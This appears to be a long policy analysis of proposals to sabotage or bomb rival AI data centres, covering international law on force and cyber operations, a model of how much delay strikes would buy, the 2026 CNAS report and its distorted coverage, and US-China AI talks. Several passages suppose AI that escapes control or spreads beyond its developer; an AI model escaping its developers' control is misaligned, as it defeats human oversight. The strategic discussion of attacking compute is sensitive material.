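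A training run fits even the looser standard poorly. Self-defence requires an imminent attack, but a rival about to finish a powerful model is about to gain a capability and may have no plan to attack. MIRI's draft treaty answers that superintelligence itself is the danger. This is closer to an argument about a catastrophic accident, for which international law has a separate plea called necessity. Necessity can excuse a breach that was the only way to prevent a grave and imminent peril, but it does not excuse aggression. It might therefore cover limited sabotage to keep an AI from escaping control, if the attacker could prove the peril, but it is unlikely to cover an air strike.

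The Charter also bans threats of force, which deterrence relies on. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening to use force is illegal if using it in that way would be illegal. By that reasoning, a public warning to bomb a rival's data centre if the rival started an intelligence recursion would be unlawful unless the bombing itself would be self-defence. Governments rarely face consequences for vague threats, and the rule might not cover them. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, which would make the legal problem harder to avoid.

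### When a cyber operation counts as force

Most writers on MAIM expect hackers to carry out the sabotage. The usual legal reference for cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study written by independent experts at the invitation of a NATO-linked cyber defence centre. Under the manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. Malware that injures people or wrecks equipment meets that standard. Some of the experts thought Stuxnet did enough damage to be an armed attack.

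Covertly sabotaging a training run may cause no physical damage, and most governments have not said clearly whether that could count as a use of force. France and the Netherlands have suggested that a cyber operation without physical damage might qualify if its effects were severe enough. A failed run could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, but few lawyers would compare that loss to a bombing.

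An operation that falls short of force can still be illegal. International law bars states from coercing one another over matters each is free to decide, which presumably include whether to develop AI. Covert sabotage might not count as coercion, since the victim may not know that anyone is pressing it to stop. France and Germany hold that a damaging intrusion can violate sovereignty even without coercion, while the United Kingdom denies that such a rule exists. Most states treat espionage between governments as lawful, or at least not clearly unlawful, under international law, though they imprison foreign spies under their own laws.

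### A commercial cluster in peacetime

Suppose a Chinese company is training a general-purpose model on a commercial cluster in China, using chips that American export controls failed to keep out. China and the United States are at peace. The model will serve ordinary customers, and the Chinese armed forces may adapt it later. American officials consider destroying the cluster.

A missile strike would breach Article 2(4), since China has not attacked anyone and the training run is not an attack. It would also start an armed conflict, as Iran's bombardment did with the UAE and Bahrain, so the rules on targeting would apply to the strike. Those rules would probably protect the cluster. It does no military work, and a model that the army "may" adapt falls well short of the near-certainty of future military use that Just Security requires. The remaining doubt would count in favour of protecting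 it.

If the company has instead signed a contract to train a targeting system for the Chinese air force on the same machines, the cluster would very likely be a lawful target in a war once that work was about to start. In peacetime the strike would still be illegal, because meeting the rules on targets does not give a state the right to start fighting. The US government would have reason to be wary of a looser rule, since American companies do military work on commercial clusters too.

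If the cluster were in Malaysia, like ByteDance's rented chips, a missile would be a use of force against Malaysia.

Malware would probably also be a use of force if it destroyed the chips, but probably not if it only corrupted the model. China could still reasonably call corrupting the model an unlawful intervention or a violation of sovereignty. If China could prove who was responsible for either attack, it could demand compensation. The 1923 cable ruling would not help Washington, because it concerned an act of war.

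China might also claim a right to respond with force. The International Court of Justice reserves armed self-defence for the gravest uses of force, but the United States has long held that any illegal use of force can justify a necessary and proportionate forcible response. By that standard, China could answer the destruction of its chips with force. A lawyer advising on American sabotage would want to avoid physical damage for that reason alone.

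### Refusing to sell and breaking in

The legal difference between withholding chips and attacking the computers that use them is well settled, partly because the International Court of Justice ruled on both trade restrictions and attacks in a single case. In the early 1980s the United States secretly mined Nicaragua's harbours and attacked its oil installations. It also cut off aid and, in 1985, imposed a full trade embargo. The court ruled in 1986 that the mining and the attacks were unlawful uses of force. It found that the embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervention, because a state need not keep trading with another unless it has promised to. The embargo was unlawful only because it broke a commercial treaty between the two countries.

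During the drafting of the UN Charter in 1945, Brazil proposed that Article 2(4) also forbid economic pressure, but the other delegations rejected it.

Chip controls can still violate trade agreements. China started a case against them at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and Washington replied that the organisation is not the place to settle matters of national security. Beijing also objects to the American claim to control chips made in other countries. If Washington lost these disputes, it would at worst have to change its rules or accept trade retaliation. A loss would not make the controls an armed attack or give China the right to respond with force.

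Export controls remain lawful even if they fail, since a state may refuse to sell something whether or not the refusal works. Their failure does little to make sabotage lawful either. A state that suffers an international wrong may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the offender comply, but these may not involve force. Smuggling breaks American law, but China never promised the United States that it would enforce American export rules, and Huawei breaks no promise by making its own chips. The United States would therefore have no wrong by China to justify countermeasures. The case would be different if a member of MIRI's proposed treaty secretly built a cluster, because it would have broken an obligation it had accepted.

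Years of failed export controls could help a state that claims self-defence or necessity show that nothing milder would have worked. This requirement resembles the moral principle of last resort, but the state must also already face an armed attack or a grave peril, and failed controls do not establish either. The case would be weaker if the cluster ran on H200s that the Commerce Department had licensed, because Washington would have to explain why it had approved and taxed the sale if it thought the chips would lead to an attack.

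## 2026: estimates of how much delay an attack would buy

In a quantitative model of strikes on American and Chinese compute, the estimated delay is one to five years for large attacks, and at most three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. The modeller had help from both sides of the MAIM dispute, with Delaney as mentor and Khoja and Abecassis giving feedback. The code is public, so readers can change the assumptions.

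### How the model works

The model starts from the compute needed to train a system of a given ability, such as a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. It projects when each country would have that much compute if nobody attacked, then removes some of the chips or future deliveries and projects the date again. The delay is the gap between the two dates.

It tracks "effective compute", which combines the number and speed of the chips with the efficiency of the methods. If researchers learn to train the same model with half the arithmetic, each chip counts as two. The modeller expects hardware to supply no more than another thousandfold increase by 2030, with the rest of the growth coming from better methods. This limits how much delay bombing can cause, because a developer keeps its knowledge after an attack. But researchers test new ideas on chips, and increasingly use them to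 run AI systems that help with the research, so losing chips also slows the search for better methods.

The model's figures for growth in the world's chips come from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean, its cluster sizes from data collected by the research group Epoch AI, and its link between chips and better methods from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's expectations can change quickly. In a quarterly update, it reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. (An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.) That shift of more than a year is as long as some of the delays the model estimates. A government planning to strike in the last year before superintelligence would need to predict when superintelligence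 would arrive.

### Why the damage fades

The strikes that the modeller calls minimal hit either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. Developers concentrate their chips at very large sites, so a few dozen sites may hold most of a country's compute. But destroying even 90 percent of that compute once barely changes the date of superintelligence if the defender keeps building. Each year adds more compute than the last, so the loss soon becomes a small part of the total.

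A simple calculation, separate from the model, shows how fast this happens. Suppose a country's stock of compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and an attack destroys a fraction *f* of it. Set the stock just before the attack at 1. After *t* years the country would have had *g*ᵗ, but it has *g*ᵗ − *f*, because later deliveries arrive as planned. Its lag is the time that normal growth takes to get from the second figure to the first:

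lag = ln[*g*ᵗ / (*g*ᵗ − *f*)] / ln *g*.

With *g* = 2.5 and *f* = 0.9, the country is about 2.5 years behind immediately after the attack, 6 months behind after one year and 2 months behind after two years. The growth rate is only illustrative, and the calculation assumes the chip factories are intact.

It also counts the chips a country has at a given moment, but research depends on work done over time. A country that is short of chips for two years runs fewer experiments in those years. Measured by all the computing it has done, it would be four months behind after two years, rather than two months. That lag also fades, but more slowly.

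The defender might not keep building, though. The modeller acknowledges that investors and insurers may not want to pay for billion-dollar targets, which would leave construction dependent on the government. If builders stopped for a year and then resumed the old schedule, the pause alone would add a year to the lag, far more than the lost chips would still account for by then. The modeller leaves out such a pause by assuming that the defender spends whatever it takes to stay on schedule.

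The other targets are chip factories, and so few make advanced chips that destroying them would probably stop more than 90 percent of new supply for years. In the model, the longest delay from this is nearly ten times the longest from destroying data centres alone. But it works best early, before most of the chips the rival will need have been made. By the time powerful models provide good evidence of danger, most of those chips are already running.

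In the model, medium strikes hit both kinds of target, and maximal strikes also destroy new data centres as they open. The table extends the simple calculation to these cases, giving the lag in chips at the same growth rate and assuming that factories stay out of action throughout.

| Attack | Immediately | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed chips destroyed once | 30 months | 6 months | 2 months |
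| 90% of new deliveries stopped | none | 10 months | 18 months |
| Both | 30 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| Both, with 90% of the remaining deliveries destroyed on arrival | 30 months | 40 months | 49 months |

When an attack hits both chips and factories, the lag in chips doesn't fade, because the stock and the deliveries have shrunk in the same proportion. The delay to AI can be shorter than this lag, since better methods make up for some of the missing hardware. In the model, even the heaviest attacks cause a delay of no more than three years if they come near the end.

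Any of the larger attacks would also be a major military operation. The modeller's conservative count is several dozen targets, some with several buildings. That is fewer than the hundreds Mazarr had in mind, but hitting them would still require a bombing campaign against a nuclear power. A government that could gain several years by destroying a handful of sites might present the attack as a limited action and offer to negotiate, but in the model, such a gain is unlikely. Maximal strikes would have to continue for as long as the attacker wanted the delay to last, and the target country would consider them a war.

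### What the defender does with the surviving chips

Before an attack, a country's compute is divided among many companies, and the leading developer spends much of its share on serving customers. A government under attack could seize the surviving chips and give them to one project. In the model, the leading developer then receives nine-tenths of the country's remaining compute and of all later deliveries, stops serving customers, and uses everything for research. In the medium scenario, this nearly cancels the delay from the attack.

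Suppose the leading developer had a quarter of the country's compute and used 63 percent of it for research, the modeller's starting figure. That research would use about 16 percent of the national total. If an attack destroyed 80 percent of the country's chips and the developer received nine-tenths of the rest, it would have 18 percent of the old total. Its research could speed up if it used all of that compute for research. An attacker would have to destroy more than about 82 percent of the country's chips to leave the developer with less research compute than before.

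A milder attack can therefore be worse for the attacker than no attack. The modeller's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to cut off American developers' supply of chips. The blockade might alarm the US government enough that it pools the chips already in the country, and the leading American project could end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

The model probably underestimates the delay, because the handover takes place in the same month as the attack. The chips would still be scattered among dozens of buildings, and some of their owners would go to court. The leading developer would also lose its revenue from customers, so the government would have to pay for everything. These obstacles would not stop a determined government for long. They would be smaller in China, where the state can direct companies more easily, so American planners should expect pooling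 to be faster there.

### How failed controls change the estimate

The modeller puts China's present share of the world's AI compute at about 14 percent and lowers it to 9 percent by the date of the attack, on the assumption that Washington will have partly closed off legal chip imports, smuggling and renting compute abroad. The estimates therefore apply to a China with less access to chips than it has now, whereas the proposals are to attack if export controls fail to restrict that access.

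If export controls failed in this way, China would have 14 percent of the world's compute instead of 9, an increase of more than half. At the illustrative growth rate of 2.5 times a year, that would put China roughly six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. An attack that only offset this leakage would recover those six months for the United States. The failure could be larger, for instance if Chinese factories learned to make advanced chips in quantity.

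Failed controls also make a single attack less effective. Refusing to sell chips has the same effect as stopping deliveries in the table. If Chinese companies can still buy, smuggle or make chips, American bombs would destroy only the chips they had at the time, and the damage would fade as it does in the first row. If the controls held China's growth to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same attack would leave it 27 months behind after one year and 15 months behind after two. An attack therefore delays a rival most when its chip supply is already restricted, which is also when an American government would have the least reason to attack.

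Even leaky export controls could delay China as much as bombing would. If they slowed the growth of Chinese compute only from 2.5 times a year to 2.2, China would be about three months behind after two years, slightly more than the lag that would remain from a single attack on 90 percent of its chips. The lag from controls would also keep growing, while the lag from the attack would keep shrinking.

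Bombing Chinese chip factories would only partly cut off China's supply of chips. TSMC, which also supplies American developers, makes the best chips smuggled into China. The chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia would survive an attack on mainland China and would then make up a larger share of the total.

### The side that is short of chips

A country that cannot catch up has the strongest motive for sabotage under the logic of MAIM. The modeller thinks that country may be China, because it is short of compute and the United States can easily make the shortage worse. The modeller also thinks neither government yet treats AI as a race for total military domination. That could change when a company develops a system with obvious military value, such as superhuman skill at hacking, and its government takes a closer interest.

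China would start with espionage and cyberattacks, which are cheap and familiar to its intelligence services. These would become less useful as defenders learned from them. After a few serious incidents, American companies might disconnect their most sensitive clusters from outside networks and screen their staff properly. China could also put its compute under state control and spend more on domestic chips, but those measures take years. It could restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, whose processing it dominates. The modeller expects this to hurt the United States less than the chip controls hurt China, since the United States could turn to Australia and Canada for supplies or relax its own environmental rules.

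A Chinese government that had run out of peaceful options might propose a mutual slowdown instead of attacking, or convince itself that AI was less dangerous than it had feared. A strike would become politically possible only if Beijing was sure that the United States was about to build a superintelligence, believed that Washington would use it aggressively to strip China of its power (for instance by overcoming its nuclear deterrent), and judged the likely retaliation worth accepting. These conditions are demanding, and the first depends on intelligence about American laboratories that critics of MAIM doubt anyone could get.

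China is also less able to carry out such an attack. The United States has far more compute, so China would have to destroy many more targets, and its armed forces are much less able to fight far from home. If China attacked the factories that supply American developers, it would also cut off the Nvidia chips that its own companies import or smuggle. A proportionate American counterstrike would then leave it further behind than before. The modeller considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible.

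Chip controls strengthen China's motive to attack and also reduce what it would lose by attacking, because a country that gets few chips from TSMC has little reason to spare TSMC's factories. Nvidia's halt in November removed one of the remaining reasons, at least while it lasts. Neither change gives China the forces to bomb the American mainland, but a blockade of Taiwan would require much less military strength, and tighter controls reduce what Beijing would lose by imposing one.

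A nuclear power with no large AI industry would have no clusters to lose, so rivals could not deter it by threatening to attack its AI. The modeller suggests that such a country might threaten both the American and Chinese projects to gain time for negotiation. Russia is the obvious candidate, as Delaney, and Hendrycks and Khoja, had already noted for other reasons.

The side with more chips also has reasons to sabotage. Root begins with a one-off game in which the United States and China each choose between cooperation and sabotage. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. For example, suppose each country scores 3 if neither sabotages and 1 if both do. If only one does, it scores 4 and its victim scores 0. Each country then always scores one point more by sabotaging, so both do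 and end up with 1 instead of 3.

In Root's version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Root then adds the prospect that AGI will produce "wonder weapons", repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. All three make the competition more intense and less stable. The result for repeated play is the most surprising, because in many such games cooperation becomes easier when players know they will meet again and can punish each other.

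Whether real governments face this dilemma depends partly on how much sabotage hurts the saboteur. If sabotage lowered the saboteur's payoff in the example by another 1.5 points, restraint would be the better choice whatever the other side did. A cyber operation with few downsides might leave the dilemma intact, but an air campaign that gains a few months at the risk of nuclear war almost certainly would not. Root's result is therefore better evidence that the two countries will hack each other's projects than that they will bomb them.

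### Attacks that do not destroy chips

The strike model covers only the physical destruction of compute. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative study of how states compete over AI, considers a wider range of attacks. It describes it as plausible that rivals would target the data centres that train and run military AI, and cites the Cold War planners' lists of airfields and missile silos. It also mentions interference through cyberspace, satellites and supply chains, and information operations that stir up existing local anger at data centres and the power and water projects they need. Some of these operations might target civilian research that AI is speeding up, in fields such as materials or quantum technology.

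The study does not estimate how much delay any of this would cause. Growth in the number of chips suggests that measures which slow construction everywhere could have more effect than their mildness implies, since they affect future chips. A campaign against planning permission would also be much less likely than a missile strike to start a war. But the target country could overrule local objections if it thought the project vital, and China probably would.

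Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for cyber sabotage. The modeller suggests that cyberattacks alone might keep states from using AI to automate research, or that the threat of economic collapse might persuade leaders to stop. Either would help deterrence more than bombing does, but nobody has measured how well they work, so a government that relied on them would be guessing.

### What the time would be worth

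A year's delay gained by force may be less useful than one gained by agreement. If an attacker struck to avoid domination but its rival recovered and built a superintelligence anyway, the rival would have proof that the attacker was dangerous and less reason to treat it generously. An attack meant to give researchers time to make AI safe would push the rival's project into hardened facilities under military or intelligence control, where the people running it would put capabilities that could defeat the next attack ahead of safety.

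The attacker could use the delay to demand inspections. The modeller notes that China, for example, might use the threat of strikes to force mutual verification, which would make it harder for the United States to build secret sites later. But a government that accepted inspectors because it had been bombed would have a strong incentive to deceive them.

Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence might still consider the delay worthwhile. But a strike near the end would gain at most three years in this model, and both governments would have to use that time for safety work while preparing for another attack. Holding back AI indefinitely with repeated strikes would be harder still, because each round would have to overcome better methods and better defences. The modeller therefore recommends working on milder forms of deterrence that leave room for later negotiation.

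## August to November 2026: a Washington report puts attack among the options

Until the summer of 2026, the best-known proposals to attack AI projects came from AI researchers and technology executives. In August the idea appeared in mainstream foreign-policy writing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) on 27 August. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of the centre's Indo-Pacific programme and worked on national security in the Obama administration. He recommended that the US government rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and he treated bombing data centres as one option to study. Two weeks later, technology sites in English and German wrongly reported that he had urged the United States to bomb Chinese data centres.

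### What Stokes assumes

Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and works out how the United States and China would then compete. He does not forecast whether or when it will arrive. AGI requires much less capability than superintelligence, the subject of most earlier arguments for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja had rejected labels of this kind as too vague to serve as a threshold.

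In the CNAS summary he lists five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, AI that escapes control, and political upheaval that might follow from any of these. He says none of them is automatic. A state with AGI would still have to find valuable tasks that the system did more cheaply than the alternatives, and he thinks it might sometimes fail to turn the system's abilities into power at all.

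That caution weakens the case for an attack, which depends on a rival's success being decisive and quick. If China needed years to turn AGI into wealth and weapons, Washington would have years to build its own system, copy the Chinese one or negotiate. A state has no right to bomb another because its economy is growing too fast, and of the five mechanisms, only the military one and the loss of control resemble dangers that governments have claimed a right to stop by force.

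Stokes also doubts that China is racing to build AGI. He considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. A government that wanted to strike a Chinese AGI project would first have to establish that one existed.

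Stokes divides the future into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is about to reach it. In the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. A preventive strike would fall in the second phase. He warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders can't see it arrive, so a government might recognise the second phase only after it had ended, too late for a strike on the training site to achieve much.

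### The options and his warnings about them

Most of what the public heard about strikes came from one South China Morning Post article, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star republished as *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). According to that article, Stokes wants the US government to consider whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures could keep China from reaching AGI first. He cites Epoch AI's estimate that American developers lead by some months, but he points to Chinese progress in robotics and other "embodied" AI, which acts through machines in the physical world, and says a surprise breakthrough could bring China close to AGI or let it get there first. In that case, he writes, Washington should consider extreme actions, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, some of them possibly before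 the system exists.

He warns that officials would have to work out which facilities to hit and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the science site Futurism, quotes him as writing that conventional munitions can destroy data centres, but that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes a blunter sentence, in which he calls this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war.

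Cyberattack seems milder to Wilkins. He quotes a passage about what a "laggard state" could do, such as sabotaging the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or hacking, and a judgement that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The "might" is important because Wildeford and Delaney had cited an American threat to answer severe cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the passage could fit either country, and it described China's position better in 2026, when American companies were ahead. An American reader could also take it as a warning about what may happen to American laboratories.

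Stokes goes furthest on espionage, recommending that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The Star reports that he thinks China's alleged theft of American intellectual property would justify this "legally and normatively".

The legal half of that claim is easier to defend, since international law does little to restrict espionage. The other half is harder, because Washington has long insisted on a distinction between spying for national security and stealing to benefit companies. In 2015 President Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its own firms an advantage. American agencies could argue that copying a Chinese AGI was defensive. But private companies own most of the American chips that would run the copy, and giving it to them would closely resemble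 the conduct Washington has complained about.

Stokes concedes that American intelligence has for decades not been organised to collect technological secrets. A spy with access to a Chinese cluster can quietly copy the model or wreck it, and wrecking it will probably end the agency's access. If a copy would let the United States catch up within months, it has much less reason to destroy the original.

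### Whether he recommends strikes

The CNAS report ends with nine recommendations, none of which is to attack. The relevant one is to hold a scenario exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene" against Chinese development of AGI. In such an exercise, officials or experts play decision-makers facing an unfolding crisis. Stokes also wants a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, which would be needed to judge when to intervene.

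At an online event on 3 September he went a little further, saying, according to The Star, that agencies including the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how an earlier generation of policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and worked from the science to the policy. So he favours planning for strikes, at least enough to know what they would require and what evidence would justify them, but he leaves open whether to carry them out.

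One reader of the coverage wrote on an internet forum that the report never mentions a military strike on China and does not contain words such as "bombing" and "espionage". That is true of the summary and introduction on CNAS's website, but other evidence suggests it is not true of the full report. Futurism and Developpez.com both quote sentences about bombing or its dangers and attribute them to the report, and the South China Morning Post describes the same argument in its own words. Most likely, the reader searched the web page and took it for the whole document. The reader did have a fair complaint about proportion, because most of the report's subjects and recommendations have nothing to do with attacks. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter that promoted the report on 2 September, presented it as a study of the choices and risks facing both sides and did not mention strikes.

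The newspaper article is about keeping China from reaching AGI *first*, but the recommended exercise is about stopping China from developing AGI. The exercise could therefore include a case the coverage missed, in which American companies already had AGI and Washington wanted to keep China from catching up. Burdette and Demelash thought a preventive war more likely in that case, which is also the more probable of the two given the American lead. An exercise limited to a sudden Chinese breakthrough would leave out the situation in which Washington is more likely to be tempted to attack.

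### Breakthroughs, not leaks

Stokes's summary recommends making sure that American resources and technology do not aid China's AI development, which would cover chip sales and probably investment and research ties. This is the closest the summary comes to discussing export controls. Stokes lists the recommendation alongside the scenario exercise without making either depend on the other, and he does not present attack as the next step after export controls fail.

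According to The Star, his condition for considering strikes is a Chinese breakthrough, which could come even if the controls worked as intended. He gives the example of robotics, where China's strength comes partly from its factories and engineers. American limits on AI chips have little effect on either.

His colleagues at CNAS discuss how the controls fall short and propose more controls in response. In work collected in the newsletter, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue that Washington should concentrate on chipmaking equipment, because restricting the machines limits what China can produce for years, while restricting chips limits what it can buy today. Egan and James Sanders had earlier criticised the decision to sell the H200. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum want developers and officials to work along the supply chain to detect and deter the large-scale copying of American models through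 distillation.

These measures suit a long competition. They would be of little use to an official who believed that a Chinese laboratory was three months from AGI, because keeping new machines out of a factory would not affect a training run already under way. Such an official might be tempted to use force even if the controls had a good record. In another CNAS report, Remler argues for judging Chinese AI by the absolute risks it creates instead of by its place in a race. By that standard, a Chinese system with dangerous capabilities would be a problem whether it came first or second, and being second would not in itself be an emergency for the United States.

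### From "consider" to "bomb"

The South China Morning Post's headline said that someone had urged the United States to *consider* strikes, which matches the article. Futurism's 4 September headline kept the word but was more urgent, with "It's Time To Consider". A week later, the technology site TechRadar left out "consider" in Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The rest of the headline attributed the instruction to a "Former Obama Admin Official". On the same day, the German site WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) described a "crazy proposal" that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres.

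Wilkins made two smaller changes that had the same effect. He called Stokes an Obama-era "national security advisor", which readers could easily confuse with the White House's most senior security post. He also joined the written sentence about bombing as a major threshold to the spoken remark about thinking through "the particulars", as if one followed the other in the report. This makes Stokes seem to recommend detailed study of bombing in particular, but in the original article the remark follows a list of actions that includes espionage.

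These distortions matter because public threats can deter or provoke even when nobody in government has made them. A Chinese intelligence analyst would presumably read the report itself, but Chinese newspaper readers, and many American ones, would know it only from the headlines and would reasonably conclude that respectable opinion in Washington favoured bombing.

### Hartung's objection and the case for planning

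William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Washington watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told the South China Morning Post that strikes on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He said it would be "the height of recklessness" to attack the centres because of what they might or might not do in future. The paper's article appeared in The Star.

Stokes agrees with the first point and has called bombing the option most likely to lead to war. The second is harder for him to answer. It applies above all to preventive strikes, which rest entirely on a forecast. He would presumably reply that agencies should find out now what evidence would make such a forecast reliable. If they conclude that no obtainable evidence could, they will have confirmed Hartung's view before a crisis.

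The best argument for an exercise is that officials who have never thought about the problem may improvise badly when an alarming intelligence report arrives. A rehearsal can expose the difficulties while little is at stake. A minister or general who had worked through the numbers in the strike model published earlier in 2026 might be less inclined to see bombing as a quick solution.

The results of an exercise tend to reflect the assumptions of its participants and designers, such as the belief in a first-mover advantage that went with aggression in RAND's *Infinite Potential*. Stokes's analysis gives reasons to doubt that belief, and an exercise that left them out would not reflect his report. The phrase "when and how" also leads players to choose a moment and a method. They should have to consider *whether* to intervene as well, with inaction, theft and negotiation scored on the same terms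 as a strike.

Planning a strike could also make the next American assessment less certain. If Beijing learned that the Pentagon was collecting intelligence on Chinese clusters to prepare the case for an attack, it might disperse them, hide them or place them under military protection. Stokes's comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly reassuring. Planners in the 1950s could measure what a bomb did, but nobody can yet measure what an AGI would do for the country that built it, so working back from the science to the policy would mean starting from a guess.

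### The Chinese reaction

The first Chinese responses came from the press. On 4 September the news site Guancha published *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (观察者网, 2026), roughly "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centres". The words "utterly reckless" were a quotation from Hartung, who is also American. The headline left out the word "consider", as Western technology sites did a week later.

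华侨网 (2026), a Chinese-language site in Montreal, carried what appears to be the same commentary. The commentator accuses Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and argues that technological competition is not a reason for war. He or she acknowledges that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, but thinks that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. The commentator also repeats China's general position that people must keep control of military AI and that governments should not turn technology into a weapon or a contest between blocs, but names no official who has applied that position to Stokes.

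The next day Kankan News's *人工智能专家* (看看新闻全球眼, 2026) carried a response from Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, under a headline that attributed the talk of attacks to American desperation. Peng is a researcher, and his comment is not an official statement either. Kankan's summary also changed what Stokes wanted from the American agencies. In the South China Morning Post, he wanted them to assess the intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, but in Kankan's version they were to assess what they would need to carry out the strikes. The original request is partly a test that a proposed strike might not pass, while Kankan's version sounds like target selection. Stokes did raise the choice of targets, so Kankan's version has some basis, but it omits the part of his proposal most likely to restrain anyone.

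### The talks between Washington and Beijing

While commentators argued about strikes, the US and Chinese governments were setting up talks on AI. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on it, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Before that meeting, Stokes and Remler had urged Trump to raise military AI with Xi and look for measures to prevent accidents. Stokes's report also recommends diplomatic channels with China to discuss the possible arrival of AGI. On 3 September he said the best outcome he could foresee from the next round was that both sides would find the talks constructive.

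After a summit later that month, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control at all times, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

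As reported, none of this includes a promise not to sabotage or strike data centres. The understanding that Bessent described would govern how armed forces use AI, so a president could personally order the bombing of a cluster without breaching it. The incident channel is more relevant. If a large training run failed for no obvious reason, or a model spread out of its developer's control, one government could ask the other what it knew before assuming the worst. This would help more with accidents than with covert sabotage, since a government that had disguised sabotage as a natural failure would be unlikely to admit it.

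In 1988 India and Pakistan, two hostile nuclear powers, agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, through several crises. Washington and Beijing could make a similar promise about their largest AI data centres, along the lines of the pledges Mazarr proposed. They would have to decide whether it covered clusters that serve both the public and the armed forces, and chips that Chinese companies rent in countries such as Malaysia. Exchanging lists would also show each side's hackers the other's most valuable sites, although satellites can already find most of the big ones. Each government would also find it much harder to tell whether the other was keeping its word about malware than about missiles.

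## Whether chip controls make an attack easier to justify

Of the main proposals for attacking AI projects, only MIRI's draft treaty clearly makes force the next step after export controls fail. People might still connect the controls with an attack. A president who had just bombed a Chinese training cluster would have to explain the decision to Congress, allies and voters, and would surely mention the years Washington had spent blocking chip sales to the project. But the record of the controls could also embarrass the president, because it includes licences, exceptions and a tax on sales. A stronger claim is that the controls prepare people to accept force well before any crisis.

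### Chips as a security threat

Governments find it hard to defend bombing something they have always treated as ordinary goods, and chip controls change how officials talk about chips. American law lets the Commerce Department restrict exports for reasons of national security or foreign policy, so anyone who wants a restriction has to describe the chips in those terms. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling. Senator Mike Rounds, who backed the bill with Senator Warner, called the smuggling "a grave national security concern" (Senator Warner's office, 2026). By July, three more chip bills were likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, from Senator Banks's office.

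Political scientists call this process securitisation. As Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described it in 1998, a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival, and an audience that agrees will accept measures it would otherwise reject. Rounds described a serious problem of theft and proposed paying informants, which falls well short of claiming a threat to survival. People who accept his description have agreed to better policing of exports, but an advocate of bombing would still have to persuade them that their survival was at stake.

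Some writers do make that larger claim, and *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, blames them for much of the danger. It recounts how researchers first discussed restricting compute to prevent misuse by anyone, and how attention then narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. American officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. The essay warns that as companies approach AGI, uncertainty could lead the American or Chinese government to consider cyber or kinetic attacks on the most advanced data centres.

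The essay treats the controls and the belief in a decisive advantage as parts of one policy, so it is hard to tell how much harm the controls do by themselves. An official who holds that belief will want to deny China chips, and may consider an attack if denial fails. Repealing the controls would leave the belief in place. The belief is also far from universal in Washington. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, because American nuclear deterrence keeps the country secure. They would rely less on punitive trade measures.

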